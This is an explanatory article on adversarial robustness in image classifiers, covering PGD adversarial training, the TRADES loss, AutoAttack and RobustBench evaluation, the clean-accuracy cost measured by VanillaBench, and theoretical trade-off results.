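# Robust and Standard Pretrained Image Classifiers, and the Cost of Adversarial Training

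## What is the difference between a standard and a robust classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, over a large collection of labelled pictures. A pretrained classifier is one whose developers have already trained it and released its weights.

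People reuse pretrained weights because training from scratch takes a great deal of labelled data and computing, and because much of what a network computes in its intermediate layers is useful for other tasks. A team with a few thousand photographs of its own can keep the pretrained layers and fit only a new last layer. In an early example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) fitted a car detector on top of the last layer of a network that had learned from about ten million YouTube images. They found that the detector no longer recognised cars after hardly visible changes to the pictures.

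A standard classifier is trained only on unaltered pictures, or on pictures with ordinary augmentation such as crops and flips. A robust classifier is trained or modified so that small worst-case changes to a picture rarely change the predicted class. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes one standard model for comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 (a widely used convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%. A robust network of the same architecture on the same leaderboard scores 92.16% on unaltered pictures and 67.73% under attack.

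The same standard network still classifies 73.46% of pictures with common corruptions correctly, according to RobustBench. These corruptions imitate natural damage, such as noise and blur, and are often easy to see. The network fails completely only when someone chooses the change specifically to fool it.

### Budgets, adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct class. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so it has 3,072 values. Pictures from ImageNet, the standard large dataset with 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that the classifier assigns to a class other than y, where the perturbation δ is no larger than a budget ε and every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

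The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can spread the change thinly or concentrate it in one place. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets differ in severity, since a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

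These thresholds are based on a judgement that a change within them doesn't alter a picture's true class. They don't cover other changes that can fool classifiers, such as rotations and shifts of colour. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every permitted perturbation. Leaving the picture alone is always permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the relation in terms of errors:

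robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of pictures that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for some permitted change to move them across. The standard WideResNet-28-10 has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%, which covers all the remaining pictures. The robust network of the same design has a natural error of 7.84% and, judging by the attacks tried on it, a boundary error of about 24.4%. Nearly all of the difference between the two networks is therefore in boundary error.

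### How small changes add up

To find a damaging perturbation, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the output. The input gradient, which is the derivative of a class score or of the loss with respect to the pixel values, provides this information. It contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the score or loss rises as that value rises. Training already works backwards through the network to compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and continuing the same computation back to the pixels gives the input gradient.

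A linear classifier shows why so little change is enough. Suppose the score for a class is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The input gradient of this score is simply the list of weights. An attacker who wants to lower the score and may move each value by at most ε should lower every value with a positive weight by ε and raise every value with a negative weight by ε. Each value then takes ε·|wᵢ| off the score, and the total drop is

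ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

For an ImageNet-sized picture with 150,528 values, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 4/255, the absolute weights sum to about 150.5. An attack can therefore move the score by about 2.4 without changing any pixel value by more than 1.6% of its range. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 2 means 88% confidence. The attack lowers that score to about −0.36 and the confidence to 41%, which flips the classifier's answer.

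Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because when each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001, the typical shift in the score is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the budget per pixel stays fixed as pictures grow, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They tested the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst change with ε = 0.25, a large budget that still left the digits readable, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

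Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same attack to work with the input gradient in place of the weights. Whether this is the main cause of adversarial examples remains open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, favor a geometric explanation. They examined the set of all inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. Most of these inputs are meaningless to a person. By one measure, the set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for natural pictures of the class. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost any picture, including pictures of other things. Both explanations depend heavily on the number of input dimensions.

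### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each picture. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the objective is

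min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures and their labels, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed.

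Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the linear attack. One update reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient of the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted set. Typical settings on CIFAR-10 are those of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*: a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps.

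Under this budget, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can range from 92 to 108. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 107. It runs the current picture through the network, computes the loss for the correct label and backpropagates to get the input gradient. If the gradient for this value is positive, a higher value means a higher loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it adds the full step of 2, which gives 109. That is outside the budget, so the projection sets the value back to 108. (It would also cut off anything below 0 or above 255.) PGD updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient from the resulting picture. The sign for this value may have changed because the other values have moved too, in which case the value would drop to 106. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16.

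The sign appears in the formula for the same reason as in the linear example. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the strongest attack on a linear function moves every value as far as possible in the harmful direction. The method is called "descent", somewhat confusingly, because it increases the loss by descending on its negative.

After PGD perturbs a batch of pictures, the training procedure updates the weights as usual, using the perturbed pictures and their correct labels. It then runs PGD again on the next batch, since the old perturbations were computed for the old weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which accounts for most of the extra computation.

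This procedure rests on two assumptions. The first is that a weight update computed at the perturbed picture reduces the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth functions and exact maximisers, but neural networks meet neither condition exactly, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the worst-case loss fell steadily in their runs. The second is that PGD comes close to the true maximum. To test this, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found many different endpoints with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search will rarely do much better on networks like theirs, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that such a search misses.

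### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training in this form uses only perturbed pictures and gives the developer no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built a loss with such a control from their split of robust error into natural and boundary error. They named it TRADES. In the common notation, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses, the weight on its second term is β:

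min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the unaltered picture, and x′ ranges over all pictures within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second term penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures. It does not use the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

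Zhang and colleagues also use PGD for the maximisation, but they start the search from a copy of the picture with a little random noise added. If the search started at x′ = x, it would never move, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes an unstable prediction relative to a wrong one. At β = 0 only the ordinary loss is left, and the result is a standard classifier. As β grows without limit, training favors a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture, which is perfectly stable but useless, so useful values lie in between. With a small residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain came by β = 1, where accuracy under attack was 44.7% and clean accuracy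 was 87.0%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy, as defined above, covers every permitted perturbation, and no one can try them all. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very shallow networks, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers instead run attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that picture, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

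In practice it was often far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. Its fixed step size suits only some networks, and the usual cross-entropy loss can make the attack fail. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but its confidence in the right class rounds to 100% and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 defence where almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

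Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's scores for up to 5,000 trial pictures, not gradients, so it can succeed even when gradients are misleading. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommended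 AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

This work led to the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models independently of the developers, publish clean and robust accuracy side by side, and offer many of the models for download. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in RobustBench's four main tracks. RobustBench admits only classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules tend to obstruct standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. The rules make the figures comparable but exclude some defences that may be sound.

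Additional attacks can lower a model's measured robust accuracy. RobustBench reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy from any known attack. For most entries the two figures agree to within a tenth of a point, but for some the gap is larger. One network's accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when perturbations computed on a related model were added to the test. Another's dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. The order at the top of the CIFAR-10 list also depends on which figure is used. The model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, falls to 73.10% after a further attack, just behind another model at 73.71%.

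Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted perturbation can change the answer on a given picture. For most networks, this bound is far too low to be useful. One exception on the leaderboard is a small network trained with verification in mind. It has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

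### Early history

The field began in 2013 with results from Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example". Their numbers are now only of historical interest. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a network kept 51% accuracy under random noise that made the pictures hardly readable, but far smaller chosen changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data. The group added such pictures to the training data, but the optimiser was too slow for this to be practical.

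Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient. Training on the resulting examples cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied one-step training to ImageNet. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, the trained network was 73.9% accurate against a one-step attack but only 1.5% accurate against an iterative one. It had learned to resist one-step perturbations, but other perturbations within the same limit could still fool it.

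Mądry and colleagues closed much of that gap in 2017 by using many-step PGD during training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

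## How much accuracy does adversarial training cost?

The average robust classifier loses about 4 to 8 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the budget, compared with a standard classifier of the same architecture. The average loss is about 9 points on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The best recent models lose less. All of these losses are considerably larger when measured against the best standard classifiers of any design.

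Most of these figures come from VanillaBench, for which Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with standard classifiers. Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model's clean and robust accuracy with those of earlier robust models. They seldom report what a standard model would score, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robustness cost 2 points or 10. Bunzel calculated the missing figure, the accuracy gap:

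accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the robust classifier − clean accuracy of a standard classifier

A gap of −8 points means that the robust classifier gets eight more pictures wrong in every hundred.

The result depends on which standard classifier goes into the formula, so Bunzel used several. Some came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. These included the best accuracy on each dataset and the median of all entries. For each robust model, Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture or, if none had been published, of a network with a related architecture (a proxy). This produced 90 exact matches and 94 proxies. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

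| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to same architecture, with proxies | Gap to same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
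| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

These averages include many models that are now obsolete. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The CIFAR-10 average includes four defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack. If we count only the ten most robust models on each track, the mean gap to the best standard model shrinks to 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.7 under ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

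### Why the choice of reference changes the answer

The robust WideResNet-28-10 from the previous section has a clean accuracy of 92.16% on CIFAR-10. That is 2.6 points below the standard network of the same design that RobustBench lists, and 3.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for this architecture. It is also 6.7 points below the median entry on Papers with Code and 7.3 points below the best. Even the 3.8-point gap nearly doubles the error rate, from 4.0% to 7.8%.

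The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The comparison with the best standard model is more practical because it measures how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing a robust classifier over the best available alternative. That loss also reflects differences in size, design and training data. Judging by the averages in the table, the same-architecture gap is about two-thirds of the gap to the best standard model on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and about half of it on ImageNet.

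The median is harder to interpret because the ImageNet entries on Papers with Code range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from experiments in which a model was given only one or a few examples of each class. The median doesn't correspond to any choice a developer would face. Bunzel also tried matching by year, but this makes almost no difference because standard classifiers had already reached their record accuracies by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and by 2022 on ImageNet.

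### Problems with the baselines

The most serious error in VanillaBench affects CIFAR-100. Many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel found no published standard accuracy. The study substitutes the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, but that figure is for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the study reports a gap of 20.21 points for a robust model with 75.13% clean accuracy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. A realistic baseline is much lower, since a standard WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Against that baseline, the model's gap is 5.6 points. Making the same correction for all six WideResNet-70-16 entries reduces the mean gap on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. The exact-match figure of 14.0 points avoids this error but covers only ten models.

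On CIFAR-10, the same proxy probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Its accuracy is 95.34%, while a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%. A standard WideResNet-70-16 is far larger than either and would probably reach at least 96.0%.

This matters for the two cases in which, according to Bunzel, a robust model beat its matched baseline. One is a WideResNet-70-16 trained for ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 with extra training data. Its clean accuracy of 95.74% is 0.40 points higher than the proxy's but lower than that of the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Two other ℓ2 models, at 95.54% and 95.51%, also beat the proxy.

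The other case, a lead of 0.39 points on ImageNet, almost certainly involves a standard classifier that the study counted as robust. Croce and colleagues include a normally trained ResNet-50 in their ImageNet table for comparison, with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's baseline for a ResNet-50 is 76.13%, exactly 0.39 points lower. The study's mean clean accuracy for the track, 73.12%, can also be reproduced only if this network is among the 30 models. Excluding it slightly widens the mean gap between the robust models and standard models of the same architecture, to about 8.8 points. Neither case is good evidence that a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy.

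For many ImageNet baselines, Bunzel used the original weights from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, rather than the newer weights trained with improved recipes. These baselines are reasonable for comparison with robust models from the same period, which were also trained with older recipes, but they understate the accuracy someone would lose today by choosing a robust classifier over a standard one.

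Training data differ as well. Bunzel calculated a second set of references meant to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best accuracy on every track is the same with and without this filter. On ImageNet, the 91.0% is the accuracy of CoCa, which was trained on very large collections of images and text. A robust model trained only on ImageNet is therefore at a disadvantage in that comparison.

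In the same-architecture comparison, the robust models often had extra training data that the standard baselines lacked. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used additional real data. Many others used generated images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. The leading CIFAR-10 model, for example, used 300 million of them. With equal data, adversarial training would probably reduce accuracy by more than the same-architecture gaps.

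VanillaBench contains no models from after 2024. It also leaves out AdvXL, a group of very large robust models that set new records for robust accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) still describes the loss of clean accuracy as an unsolved problem that may limit practical use.

Some captions in the VanillaBench paper contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables include a model at 93.6%. The figures here come from the tables, which agree with RobustBench on this point.

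### The most robust models

Under AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model, which adds a filtering step to an already robust network, ranks first on all four tracks. On CIFAR-10, as the previous section described, a further attack lowered one such model's accuracy and moved it out of first place. In the lowest known figures that Croce and colleagues list, the leading MeanSparse models on the other three tracks also lose accuracy and drop out of first place.

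| Track | MeanSparse model: clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy | Leader by lowest known figure: clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
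| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures, which are 2 to 3 points too high for these models. This doesn't affect the clean accuracies or, therefore, the gaps. Even the best ImageNet model misclassifies about 40% of images under attack, and the best CIFAR-100 model about 57%.

Hybrid systems that combine a standard network with a robust one lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one such system, MixedNUTS, at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than that of the leading single network, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

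The loss of clean accuracy also depends heavily on how developers carry out the training. Croce and colleagues list three robust ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, all tested at 4/255. The first, from a method designed for speed, has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy. The second has 62.56% and 29.22%, and the third 64.02% and 34.96%. Against the 76.13% baseline, they lose 20.5, 13.6 and 12.1 points of clean accuracy, and the network that loses the least is also the most robust. With a fixed training method, developers can trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing a setting such as the TRADES weight β, but the robustness gained for a given loss of clean accuracy varies between methods.

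Differences of a point or two in accuracy between ImageNet models mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of 17 RobustBench models on 1,000 validation images. Eleven of them had clean accuracy 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than on the leaderboard. The standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.4 points when accuracy is near 75%, so the choice of images could explain most of the difference. The ranking of these eleven models by accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed.

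### How the cost varies with the budget and the number of classes

The averages for the four tracks mix different architectures and methods, so they poorly isolate the effect of the budget or the dataset. A better comparison uses three WideResNet-28-10 networks that one research group trained with the same general method, which relies on generated images. Exact baselines exist for this architecture on both datasets.

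| Dataset and budget | Standard clean accuracy | Robust clean accuracy | Gap | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 96.00% | 95.16% | −0.8 | 4.0% to 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.00% | 92.44% | −3.6 | 4.0% to 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.75% | 72.58% | −8.2 | 19.3% to 27.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy about four times as much under the ℓ∞ budget as under the ℓ2 budget. This is consistent with the ℓ∞ budget being more severe, although neither budget contains the other. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single pixel value to change by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow.

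RobustBench fixes one budget for each norm and dataset, so we can't tell from its results how clean accuracy changes as ε grows within a single norm. We can be certain only about ε = 0, where the attacker can't change anything and adversarial training is the same as ordinary training.

With the same ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than twice as many percentage points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. But it increases the standard network's error rate by a smaller proportion on CIFAR-100, about 42% compared with 89% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but only a tenth as many training images per class, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

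Networks trained without generated or extra images lose more accuracy, but the order is the same. A WideResNet-70-16 trained this way has a clean accuracy of 90.90% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 85.29% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, and 60.86% on CIFAR-100.

ImageNet is hard to compare directly with the CIFAR datasets. It has 1,000 classes, but its ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is half theirs, and its images are much larger. Its average gap is smaller than CIFAR-100's, but this doesn't show that robustness is easier to achieve on ImageNet.

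*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a second trade-off: training a network to resist ℓ∞ attacks typically weakens its resistance to ℓ2 attacks. A developer who needs protection against both has to balance ℓ∞ robustness, ℓ2 robustness and clean accuracy.

### Fog, noise and other corruptions

Adversarial training usually improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for ℓ∞ robustness without extra data classifies 76.37% of these images correctly, compared with 73.46% for the standard network, even though the robust network's clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower. With extra data, the best ℓ∞ network reaches 82.82% and the best ℓ2 network 88.23%. These networks are much larger than the standard one, which may account for part of the improvement.

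The average includes some large losses. In an example that Croce and colleagues provide with their software, the standard network classified 74.4% of pictures with the heaviest fog correctly. Three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly, although all three have clean accuracies above 85%. For a camera used outdoors, this loss could matter far more than a few points of clean accuracy.

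Croce and colleagues refer to an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fog mainly affects broad, gradual differences in brightness, while noise affects fine detail. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps against noise, but more on the broad differences that fog weakens.

The average benefit may not carry over to ImageNet either. Croce and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 with 39.48% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2, a wider network, with 36.09%. The robust network loses less accuracy to corruption, but it still scores lower because its accuracy on clean pictures is 8 points lower.

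Developers who mainly care about natural damage can use methods that sacrifice less clean accuracy than adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which uses random mixtures of ordinary transformations of each picture, reaches 49.33% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, about 10 points more than the standard network. Its accuracy on clean pictures is 77.34%, slightly higher than the standard network's 76.72%. On CIFAR-10, a small WideResNet trained with AugMix reaches 88.82% on corrupted pictures and 95.08% on clean ones.

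### Uneven losses and unreliable confidence

RobustBench and VanillaBench report accuracy averaged over all classes, so their tables don't show whether some classes lose more than others. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of test pictures in each class, an average loss of 5 points could mean 5 points in every class, or 25 points in two classes and none in the other eight. If mistakes in one class are especially serious, a developer would have to measure accuracy on that class separately.

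Adversarial training also changes a classifier's confidence in its answers. Croce and colleagues found that robust models are significantly underconfident, meaning they assign their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies. This is a problem for any system that uses those probabilities directly, for example to weigh a classifier's answer against other evidence. But if the underconfidence is fairly uniform, a developer can largely correct it by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which raises the confidence without changing any answer.

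Rescaling helps little when a classifier is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, studied this problem in selective classification, where a system declines to answer or hands the case to a person when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They compared adversarial training methods on clean, attacked and corrupted images, using the same architectures and augmentations. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty less useful for identifying wrong answers. Such a classifier is harder to fool, but when an attack succeeds, the system is more likely to accept the wrong answer.

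This loss may be avoidable. Sournac and colleagues developed a training method that penalizes changes under attack in both the classifier's prediction and its uncertainty. It balanced robustness and reliable uncertainty better than the earlier methods they tested.

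## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy?

Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures in part because it stops a classifier from using faint patterns that are helpful on those pictures but easy for an attacker to reverse. Researchers disagree about whether any training method could avoid this drop in accuracy. Some have constructed tasks in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Others argue that a classifier can be both on real pictures, but that current methods fail to find one because they use too little data, have a flawed objective or try to fit too many features into one network.

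Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 under several ℓ∞ budgets. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% after standard training, 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. At 8/255, mixing unaltered images into every training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

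### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues explained this pattern with an artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is nearly useless alone, since its sign matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak features.

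An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature. This moves their mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, the mean for the opposite class, so their average almost always gives the wrong class. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this problem affects every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

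p / (1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof relies on attacked examples looking like clean examples of the other class. An example is misleading if x₁ has the wrong sign, which happens 5% of the time. When an example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 is attacked, its weak features look like those of class −1, so it looks exactly like a misleading example of class −1. A classifier that correctly answers −1 on the misleading example will also answer −1 on the attacked one, where the correct answer is +1.

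A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets 1% of clean examples wrong. Even if all its errors are on misleading examples, it gets only a fifth of those wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked non-misleading examples right. Non-misleading examples make up 95% of the total, so they contribute at most 19 percentage points to its accuracy under attack. The attacked misleading examples add nothing, because they look like clean non-misleading examples of the other class, which this classifier always gets right.

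More training data can't help, since the limit applies even to the best possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, in this task, ordinary training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) produces more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only x₁ and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error, and illustrated the split with a starker example. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes, so every point is within ε of the other class. The table shows the split for both tasks.

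| Task | Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reliable and many weak features | Average of the weak features | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One reliable and many weak features | Reliable feature only | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Alternating strips | Correct class for every strip | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating strips | Same class everywhere | 50% | 0% | 50% |

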